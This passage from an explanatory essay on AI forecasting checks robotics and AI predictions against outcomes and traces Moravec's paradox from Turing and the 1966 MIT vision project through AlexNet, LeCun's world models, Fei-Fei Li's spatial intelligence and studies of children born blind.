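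This error is more serious than the one about test scores, which rose more slowly than forecast in 2025, because all the model's later dates depend on how much AI speeds up research. But the figure of 1.7 is an estimate, and METR allowed for a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would make the model's error much smaller.

### Driverless cars, radiologists and household robots

Predictions about machines that see and move have a longer record, and much of it comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050.

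In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces 20 predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. By his account, none of the 18 that were due by the end of 2025 had come true.

His own predictions mostly take the form "no earlier than". Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, brought them up to date in August:

| Prediction | No earlier than | What had happened by August 2026 |
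|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from a van into a house, in a demonstration | 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot gets around almost any US home, in a demonstration | 2026 | No demonstration |
| A robot helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 |
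| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco since about the start of 2025, with remote human help |

Brooks judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, but the format of his predictions makes his record look better than it is. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the machine arrives before it. He has already counted the prediction about elderly care as correct, and it would still be correct if such a robot arrived in 2090. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that the executives were too hopeful, but weak evidence that Brooks knew when anything would happen.

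The taxi service in San Francisco is the case that could count against Brooks, depending on how "driverless" is defined. By his own reckoning, the service arrived eight years before the date he forecast. He doesn't accept it as driverless, because the cars call on remote staff when they are stuck. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for a human to confirm what to do that they blocked junctions. But a passenger in San Francisco can travel with nobody in the driver's seat, which is what most people in 2018 would have pictured. By that definition, Brooks's forecast was years too late, while the executives' forecasts were years too early.

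Reading a radiology scan requires sight but not movement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades public predictions, lists "radiologists obsolete" as a miss for 2021. That label overstates his forecast. Software could read scans better than a radiologist without replacing her, because she also decides which scans to order, performs procedures and talks to other doctors. Hinton was wrong about the need for radiologists, but the continued demand for them doesn't show how well machines can see.

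### Do forecasts run late for mathematics and early for robots?

The cases so far suggest that forecasters have been too slow about mathematics and code and too hopeful about machines that perceive and act. Sorting them by who made the forecast makes the pattern less clear:

| Forecasters | Mathematics, code and other computer work | Seeing and moving |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Too early | Too early |
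| Surveyed AI researchers | Far too late on a famous problem | Too early on folding laundry |
| Forecasting panels | Mostly too late | Few results yet |
| Brooks | Few dated predictions | Too late on taxis, too hopeful about home robots |

Executives have predicted progress too early in both kinds of work. AI Forecast Ledger's other misses include the claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. Executives made most of the forecasts about physical machines that were too early, and panels and surveys produced most of the forecasts about mathematics that were too late, so some of the apparent difference between kinds of work may come from who made the forecasts.

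The fairest test compares forecasts that the same people made at the same time. In the 2016 survey, researchers' median forecast for a machine that could write a high-school essay was 2026, but language models were doing it in 2022. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry in about six years. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* noted that machines still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. Laundry fits the pattern of physical tasks taking longer than forecast, but Angry Birds doesn't, because a machine can play it without handling objects. Asterisk concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the speed of progress "just right".

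Fewer of these cases are independent than it seems. The eighteen failed dates for driverless cars came from one industry during one boom, so they are closer to one error than to eighteen. That leaves perhaps three cases (cars, radiology and laundry) in which forecasts about perception or movement were too early. If errors were equally likely to be early or late, all three would be early one time in eight. The forecasts that were too late, on FrontierMath, time horizons and the Millennium Prize problem, are no more independent, since their errors all follow from the same acceleration after 2024.

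Two other differences between the forecasts could explain the pattern even if perception isn't especially hard. The forecasts about cars and radiologists date from 2016 and 2017, while those about mathematics date from 2024 and 2025. The older forecasts also concerned services that customers would pay for and regulators would allow, while most of the newer ones concerned test scores. A car that drives well on 99% of trips makes an impressive demonstration but is too unreliable to use as a taxi, whereas a model that solves 94% of FrontierMath gets credit for every problem it solves. Forecasts made in 2025 about what robots would do in a laboratory by 2027 would be a better comparison, but hardly any have reached their deadlines.

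Even a clear pattern in the milestone forecasts might not hold for forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short-term, exact questions and badly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on short-term questions gives little indication of which group is right about HLMI.

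## Why did perception come to be thought harder than reasoning?

People who expect physical work to be the last kind that machines take over often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make a computer reason than to make it see or walk. Early AI researchers mostly assumed the opposite. They worked on chess and logic because those seemed the hardest things people do.

### Turing's two routes

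In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that considered building a thinking machine by replacing every part of a person with machinery. Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, lists the parts Turing had in mind, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motorised hands. A computer of "immense size" would control the body from a distance. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, quotes Turing's suggestion that the machine might learn for itself by roaming the countryside.

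Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He proposed finding out what a brain could do more or less without a body, starting with games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. According to Brooks, much of AI research in its first decade was on games, translation and mathematics. Few of those researchers are likely to have got the idea from Turing's report, which was not published until 1970.

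In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) didn't know whether work on machine intelligence should start with chess, as many people thought, or with giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He wanted people to try both. He didn't think eyes were essential, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that a pupil can learn as long as she and her teacher can communicate somehow.

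In the same paper, Turing put the brain's storage at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower values. He believed that higher thinking used only a very small fraction of it and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. A machine with 10⁹ bits might therefore pass for a person in typed conversation, at least against a blind opponent. He gave no evidence for these guesses, but Moravec came to a similar view decades later, after trying to make a robot see.

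### A summer's work on vision

In July 1966 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assigned its summer workers to build part of a visual system. Under the schedule in *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), their programs were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background by the end of July. In August they would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a program that could name the objects it was shown.

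Papert divided the work among eleven people. Some wrote functions for colour and texture, while others wrote programs to join points with similar surfaces into regions and trace the outlines. The system would recognise an object by comparing these regions with descriptions a programmer had written. The description of a cylinder, for example, specified one smooth convex face and another outlined by two parallel straight lines and two parallel curves.

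Papert promised only "a significant part of a visual system" from the summer project, though people often retell it as MIT's attempt to solve vision. He expected to get from recognizing plain bricks to recognizing cups in about two months. More than four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, were still seeking money for a vision project. Hand-written descriptions work for bricks, but a cup's outline changes with the viewing angle, its handle may be hidden, and its shadow has edges too.

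### Was the computer too slow?

John McCarthy thought AI needed better ideas more than faster machines, and joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec came to disagree in the early 1970s while programming the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, to judge depth from pairs of images. He recalls that the machine was hopelessly slow even for that task.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that computers fell short of the human visual system by a factor of about a million. He compared AI to early aviation. Designing an aeroplane with a weak engine is miserable work, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings later. Researchers with fast computers could try many crude methods and keep the ones that worked, instead of having to search for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

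McCarthy's reply used Moravec's own numbers against him. Moravec had calculated that the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as sharpening, to an image of a million points. He had also assumed that the visual cortex was about a thousand such operations deep:

160 seconds × 1,000 operations = 160,000 seconds

That is less than two days. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw properly but slowly.

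Moravec had no such program, so McCarthy was right that researchers in 1976 did not know how to program sight. But the same arithmetic supports Moravec's advice about experiments. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can test fewer than 200 a year, which makes it hard to find out what works.

McCarthy and Moravec disagreed less than this exchange suggests. McCarthy thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision, and he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Ten years later, reviewing the manuscript of *Mind Children* for its publisher, he called its projections of computing power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" (McCarthy, 1986, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*). He accepted that computers would keep getting faster but doubted that speed was the main thing AI lacked.

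Moravec never accepted that existing hardware was enough for perception. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that the idea could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

Some history also supported Moravec's view. He calculated that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 ones as computing became far cheaper. Their machines then reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997, and computers began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This is what one would expect if a lack of computing power had been holding perception back, but it isn't proof, because researchers had also had thirty years to improve their methods.

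### The evolutionary argument

The paradox got its name from a passage in *Mind Children*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. His explanation has four steps:

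1. Natural selection improves abilities gradually, so an ability that has mattered to survival for longer should be better designed.
2. Animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had about 10,000 times as long to work on the first.
3. People are therefore superb at seeing and moving but mediocre at reasoning.
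4. An engineer who wants to match people at sight has to equal a highly refined design. To match them at reasoning, she only has to equal a rough one.

People misjudge how hard perception and reasoning are because seeing is unconscious and feels effortless, while reasoning feels like work. Moravec thought reasoning was "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seemed hard because humans were new to it.

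Brooks (1990) gives nearly the same account in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He dates single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He concludes that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are fairly simple to add once a creature can move around a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. His better-known *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) makes the same argument.

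Brooks considers the obvious objection that evolution may have sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the slow part. He answers that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. This is a good argument about robots, but it doesn't show that a program for proving theorems needs a body.

### Opposite lessons from the same story

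Moravec and Brooks both believed that building mobile robots was a good route to general AI, but they disagreed about what the robots lacked. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1985) argues that in animals "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) recommends solving the problems of perception and control step by step on a moving machine.

Moravec attributed the difficulty of perception to limited computing power. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold increase over the next decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. The increase arrived roughly on time, but in 2004 he compared the vehicles that used it to guppies.

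Brooks thought the standard design was wrong. In it, a vision program turned the scene into symbols, such as "box", "banana" and "above", and a separate reasoning program worked out what to do. But no single description suits every task, he argued. A robot reaching for bananas needs to know where they are, while one checking whether they are rotten needs different information. He wanted to connect sensors to actions directly, in layers that each produced a complete behaviour, without a central model of the world. Since "the world is its own best model", a robot could look again whenever it needed to know something.

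Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. The program that found cans steered the robot until its arm was in front of one, but did not send the arm a message. The arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert also took cans that people handed to it.

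Brooks's group built two other robots, Tom and Jerry, partly to show how little computation this approach required. Each was a toy car controlled by a single chip with 256 logic gates, and it could wander, avoid obstacles and follow moving objects. Herbert needed more. Its laser scanner produced an image of 256 by 32 points every second, and four processors could each spend about 30 instructions on each point:

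256 × 32 points × 30 instructions × 4 processors ≈ 1 million instructions per second

That is a thousandth of the computing power Moravec thought was needed to match the retina alone. But Herbert only had to find things shaped like drink cans, and the laser measured distance for it. Perception can take little computation when a robot needs to notice only one kind of object, whereas Moravec was estimating how much it takes to see everything a person can.

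### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

The history of life is weaker evidence for the difficulty of perception than Brooks's dates suggest. Almost 3 billion of life's 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrate appeared, and for most of that time life consisted of single cells and other simple organisms. McCarthy made this point to Moravec in 1976. If slow evolution implies a hard problem, then the hardest problem was building a cell, which AI developers don't need to do.

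In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a narrower version of the argument. He points out that communication between animals is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. An ability's age matters only if selection for it was also strong, and communicating well brings little advantage when other members of the species do it badly. Sight and movement are both old and strongly selected. As a rough guide to how much selection an ability has undergone, Erdil suggests comparing the best performers with average ones who have had equal training. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, which suggests that evolution has done little to perfect mathematical ability. He admits that this measure doesn't always work.

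Erdil also makes an argument about DNA that undermines Moravec's claim that the brain encodes "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes to record, so evolution can't have specified them one by one. It must have supplied a general layout, some instincts and a good way of learning, and each child then learns to see. An engineer whose learning method is less efficient might make up for it with more examples.

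The order in which machines have reached various milestones gives the evolutionary argument only partial support:

| Ability | Rough evolutionary age | When machines managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | Under 100,000 years | 1997 |
| Pick out the cats in a photograph as well as people do | Hundreds of millions of years | 2010s |
| Write a high-school essay | Under 5,000 years | 2022 |
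| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Under 100,000 years | 2026 |
| Get around almost any US home | Hundreds of millions of years | Not by August 2026, according to Brooks |

Chess and household robots fit the argument. The essay doesn't, because writing is far younger than sight, so machines should have learned to write essays before they learned to recognise objects. The mathematics problem is a less fair test, since almost nobody can solve one, while almost everybody can spot a cat. Recognising objects is also only one part of seeing.

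Erdil's forecast has been more accurate. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. He gave an evolutionary reason, but he also argued that AI systems can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and that programmers have put huge amounts of code online. The forecast's success therefore doesn't show that evolution explains the order of automation.

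Sight may also have been hard partly because early AI researchers had the wrong kind of machine for it. A machine built to carry out exact instructions one after another suits logic and chess. Brooks (1991) argues in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the standard design of computers pushed AI towards particular models of thought, while intelligence in animals works completely differently.

### Does the paradox rest on selected examples?

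Allen Newell, another founder of AI, called a version of the paradox a myth in 1983, five years before *Mind Children*. Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox* quotes him as saying that people in the field had come to believe higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were very difficult.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks that only people or only computers do well, because the tasks that are easy for both are dull and work on those that are hard for both makes no progress.

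This selection could create an apparent paradox even if difficulty for people and difficulty for computers were unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers. If researchers ignore the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other. The Berkman Klein Center's own *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarises Narayanan's view as the claim that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts.

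The objection works well against the popular rule that whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec's own claim, which was about perception and movement in particular. AI researchers did not pick those examples afterwards to fit a theory. When Papert's team started on vision in 1966, they mistakenly expected to make quick progress.

Matching or surpassing the best human reasoners has taken enormous amounts of computing, contrary to another common version of the paradox, which holds that reasoning needs very little. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue needed 3,000 times the computing power of the retina to win at chess. OpenAI used thousands of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Playing checkers as well as an ordinary adult may still take little computation.

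Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a single skill. Moravec admired 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks, but they worked only where somebody could write down all the rules. Law and medicine also require common sense, which people find easy and those programs lacked. Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in scientific research was still "very much unsolved", but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 mean that this is no longer true in at least one field. The results also fit his suggestion that AI reasons best where it can get quick and accurate feedback, since a computer can check a proof but no program can reliably tell a good legal argument from a bad one.

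### The vision breakthrough of 2012

Until about 2012, people cited computer vision alongside robotics as proof of the paradox. Then image recognition improved so sharply that they stopped mentioning vision, as Narayanan notes.

The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network trained on more than a million photographs that people had labelled. The network predicted a label for each photograph, and a training program adjusted its connections to make the right label more likely next time, so its programmers did not have to write descriptions of cups or cylinders as Papert's team had. It ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games that can do many simple calculations at once. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but the method needed GPUs, which people had only recently begun to use for AI.

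AlexNet also shows what was missing from McCarthy's test. In 1976 he had asked why Moravec couldn't demonstrate vision at two days per picture. A program that already knows how to see could run that slowly and still be impressive, but a program that has to learn from a million pictures could not:

160,000 seconds × 1,000,000 pictures ≈ 5,000 years

AlexNet's images were smaller than Moravec's, which would shorten the wait, but it would still be too long for practical research. The network also had to process the whole collection of images many times.

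McCarthy and Moravec were each right about a different period. In 1976 the field lacked a workable method, as McCarthy said. By 1988, when *Mind Children* came out, most of the method existed but computers were too slow for it, as Moravec said. Methods continued to matter after 2012. At the rate of improvement Hernandez and Brown measured, matching AlexNet in 2019 took about a fortieth of the computation it had taken in 2012.

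Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to see, but not how many photographs it would need to learn from or who would label them. A faster computer with only a few hundred photographs would not have been enough.

AlexNet is less favourable evidence for Brooks's lesson. It had no body and could not move or act, yet it advanced object recognition more than decades of mobile robots had. The people who labelled its photographs did have bodies, so their labels may have given it some of what they had learned by living in the world. Naming the objects in a photograph is also a different task from Herbert's, since AlexNet could label a drink can but had no way of picking one up.

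For image recognition, the episode supports Moravec's lesson over Brooks's, provided that labelled data counts alongside computing power. It also weakens the paradox as a guide to dates. Object recognition is an old and highly evolved ability, but computers, which could not do it in 1988, could by 2013. Narayanan warns that people who take comfort from slow progress in robotics could be surprised in the same way.

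## Can a machine learn from text what people learn through their senses?

AlexNet needed a million labelled photographs as well as faster chips. Yann LeCun, whose research in the 1980s led to networks like AlexNet, believes that data from the senses is also what separates today's language models from people. His best-known argument for this is a calculation of how much a small child has seen.

### The four-year-old and the language model

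By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second, then

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

In July 2026, LeCun told a conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes his conclusion: "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs."

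Two years earlier, he had put the child 50 times ahead. The slides for a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, show how he got there:

| Input | March 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through both optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | About 2 megabytes a second, judging by the total |
| Child's total by age four | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Text for the language model | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
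| Child's data divided by the model's | About 50 | About 1 |

The child's total fell tenfold and the text total rose fivefold, which accounts for the whole factor of 50.

Both figures for the optic nerve have some support. Discover Magazine explains the higher one, 25 megabytes a second for two eyes. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and a fibre firing at its top rate of 50 pulses a second, with 2 bits in each pulse, carries 100 bits a second. But most fibres fire far more slowly. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas, scaled the result up to a human eye, and got about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. The lower figure is better supported because it is based on recorded nerve signals rather than a theoretical maximum.

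The revision changes the argument, because a child who had seen 50 times more data might simply have had more to learn from. If the totals are equal, the child must be getting more out of each byte or getting something that text doesn't contain. LeCun's complaint is mostly about algorithms, which he thinks can't yet learn from the video that already exists.

### How much of what a child sees is information?

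What we see barely changes from one moment to the next. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in more than 100 megabytes without learning much. Lex Fridman raised a related objection when he interviewed LeCun in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video. Stating that dropped cups fall takes a few dozen bytes, while a video of one falling takes millions.

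LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated, and that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Fridman, because it is a separate reason for thinking text is insufficient and would apply even if a child's eyes delivered very few bytes.

The size of the child's total depends on where one measures it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, contrast the senses, which gather at least a billion bits a second, with human behaviour, which runs at about 10. Multiplying various rates by 16,000 hours gives these totals:

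| What is measured | Rate | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light receptors in one eye | 1.6 billion bits a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
| Both optic nerves, 2024 figure | 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Both optic nerves, 2026 figure | 2 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| A high-quality YouTube stream | 8 million bits a second | 6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Human behaviour | 10 bits a second | 7 × 10⁷ bytes |

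The YouTube rate is from Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. The last row comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the text on the internet. Depending on the row, the child's total ranges from a hundred times the language model's to a millionth of it.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. It doesn't mean that a child learns only 72 megabytes in four years. In typing, for example, the figure counts which key someone chooses but not how hard they press it. A toddler who watches a ball roll under a sofa and come out the other side may learn something about balls without doing anything the figure would count. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in memory tests, which suggests that people are slow at deliberately storing information as well as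 at acting on it. But nobody knows how much a child absorbs without trying.

Compressing the data doesn't settle the matter either. Removing repetition shrinks video more than it shrinks text, but neither file size shows how much of the content would help anyone understand the world. A better test is to take a sense away and see what the learner fails to learn. Before discussing those tests, this section describes how LeCun would have a machine learn from sight.

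### Predicting a scene without its pixels

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next token is never certain, but the number of possible tokens is limited, so the model can give each one a probability. LeCun spent about ten years trying to do the same with video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls being surprised that prediction worked so well for text, because he had expected the breakthrough to come from video.

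Video is harder because there is no list of possible next frames. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine the pattern on the carpet that is about to appear. A network that has to predict every pixel keeps its average error low by blending all the possible carpets into a blur.

LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene and ignores the pixels:

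1. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts of a video clip into a set of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the numbers that describe the hidden parts.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct numbers.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

For the hidden parts of the clip,

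error = | P(E(visible parts)) − E′(complete clip) |

where E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. The encoder is free to leave out the carpet's pattern, because including something unpredictable would only increase the error. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, with which a physicist can predict the pressure in a tank without following a single molecule. The obvious way to cheat is for the encoder to produce the same numbers for every clip, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Using a slow copy that the error doesn't directly adjust helps to prevent this.

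The best-documented version is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta built (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. When given clips of many different hand movements, the model identified the movement correctly 77.3% of the time. It also predicted what someone in a kitchen would do next better than any other model available at the time.

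The team also measured how much each change to the training improved the results. Using eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point. An encoder about three times as large added 1.5 points, longer training added 0.8, and longer, sharper clips added about 0.7, bringing the average to 88.2%. If a lack of passive video were the main limit on performance, an elevenfold increase should have helped more. The tests may partly explain the small gain, since they mostly involve naming objects and actions, and a model scoring in the high eighties has limited room to improve.

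A million hours is also more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2 clearly lacks a four-year-old's common sense, though it saw small, low-resolution clips and had no control over what it was shown. The amount of footage supports LeCun's view that the world has enough video, but the model's shortfall counts against any simple rule that more visual data produces more common sense.

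To make the model useful for a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. This predictor estimates how a given movement will change the scene, so it is a world model in the full sense. The robot receives a photograph of the goal. A planning program tests many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. The robot makes only the first movement, and the program then replans from a new image. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else, though for that task people also had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps.

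Later versions are better at planning. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained the world model and the choice of actions together. The success rate rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. The model still failed more than half of the long tasks, and it is far from being able to clear a dinner table, LeCun's usual example of something any ten-year-old can do.

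Some evidence suggests that JEPAs learn simple physics. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested an earlier version of V-JEPA on pairs of video clips in which one clip showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On the IntPhys test, the error was larger for the impossible clip 98% of the time, while models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. But on a harder test with more realistic scenes, which Meta released a few months later, video models in general scored at about chance, while people got nearly everything right.

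LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. In April 2026 he called language models a dead end, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His timeline is much longer than that of the forecasters in the third section, who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

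LeCun's record on language models is mixed. His 2024 slides list "reasoning, planning, math" among the things they are not good for, and AI has since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. He might reply that a system that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is no longer a pure language model, a distinction he draws in his conversation with Manyika. That is fair, but developers built those systems by adding to language models, not by replacing text with video. His examples from the physical world have held up better. As of July 2026, nobody sells a robot that can do what a ten-year-old can do around the house.

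### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, led the creation of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. She agrees with LeCun about what language models lack. In a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she calls them "wordsmiths in the dark". She thinks they need spatial intelligence, the ability to understand where things are, how they fit together and what will happen when they move. A driver uses it to judge the shrinking gap between bumper and kerb. Li argues that it also underlies abstract discoveries, citing James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by building models from metal plates and wire.

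If she is right, a machine with poor spatial understanding should therefore struggle even with desk work, including parts of chemistry, engineering and design.

Li and LeCun disagree about the remedy. World Labs, which Li founded in 2024, builds models that generate complete three-dimensional scenes that a user can walk around in and a robot could practise in. LeCun thinks generating all that detail is a mistake. But film-makers and game designers need that detail, so Li's approach can make money even if it turns out to be a poor way to teach a machine physics. Neither Li's company nor LeCun's has published a comparison of the two approaches using the same data and compute.

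Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the term "world model" is precise enough to test. The Chinese feature article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports her view that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI systems are missing. She says researchers haven't agreed on what a world model has to represent, or shown that representing physical reality would lead to general intelligence.

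The same article describes a 2024 experiment that seems to show the limits of learning from sequences of symbols. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The model gave valid directions almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about 67% when they closed 1% of the streets, and the map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist. 蒋 takes this as a sign that the model had descriptions of journeys but no mental map. But when Vafa's team trained another model on random routes through the city, its map was much more accurate. That model had also learned only from written directions, so the first model's problem was at least partly that taxi drivers stick to sensible routes.

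### What people born blind know

LeCun's calculation counts only data from the optic nerves. By that measure, a child born blind has taken in no data by the age of four. Hearing can't make up the difference, since each auditory nerve has only about 30,000 fibres, compared with a million in each optic nerve. Yet blind children grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, which is the strongest evidence against inferring intelligence from the amount of visual data a child receives.

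Blind children's language learning also weakens the best argument for the importance of vision, which is that children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models are trained on. A child hears perhaps 10 million words a year, or 40 million by age four. The language model in LeCun's 2024 slides had trained on 7.5 trillion, nearly 200,000 times as many. According to the argument, something other than words must be helping the child, and sight is the obvious candidate. But blind children hear no more words than sighted ones, and they learn to talk at about the same age or a few months later.

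People born blind even learn to talk about seeing. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl called Kelli who had been blind since birth. When they asked her to "look up", she reached up with her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tipped back their heads. She used "look" for exploring with her hands, but she understood that other people look with their eyes and can do it from a distance.

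In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but both groups reasoned alike about whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. They judged that two bananas probably match because they are the same kind of fruit, and two stop signs because their colour serves a purpose, but that two cars may well differ. Both groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects that none of them could have heard of, and gave similar explanations. These results are close to the opposite of what the philosopher John Locke believed, which was that a blind person might memorise facts about colours but could never understand them.

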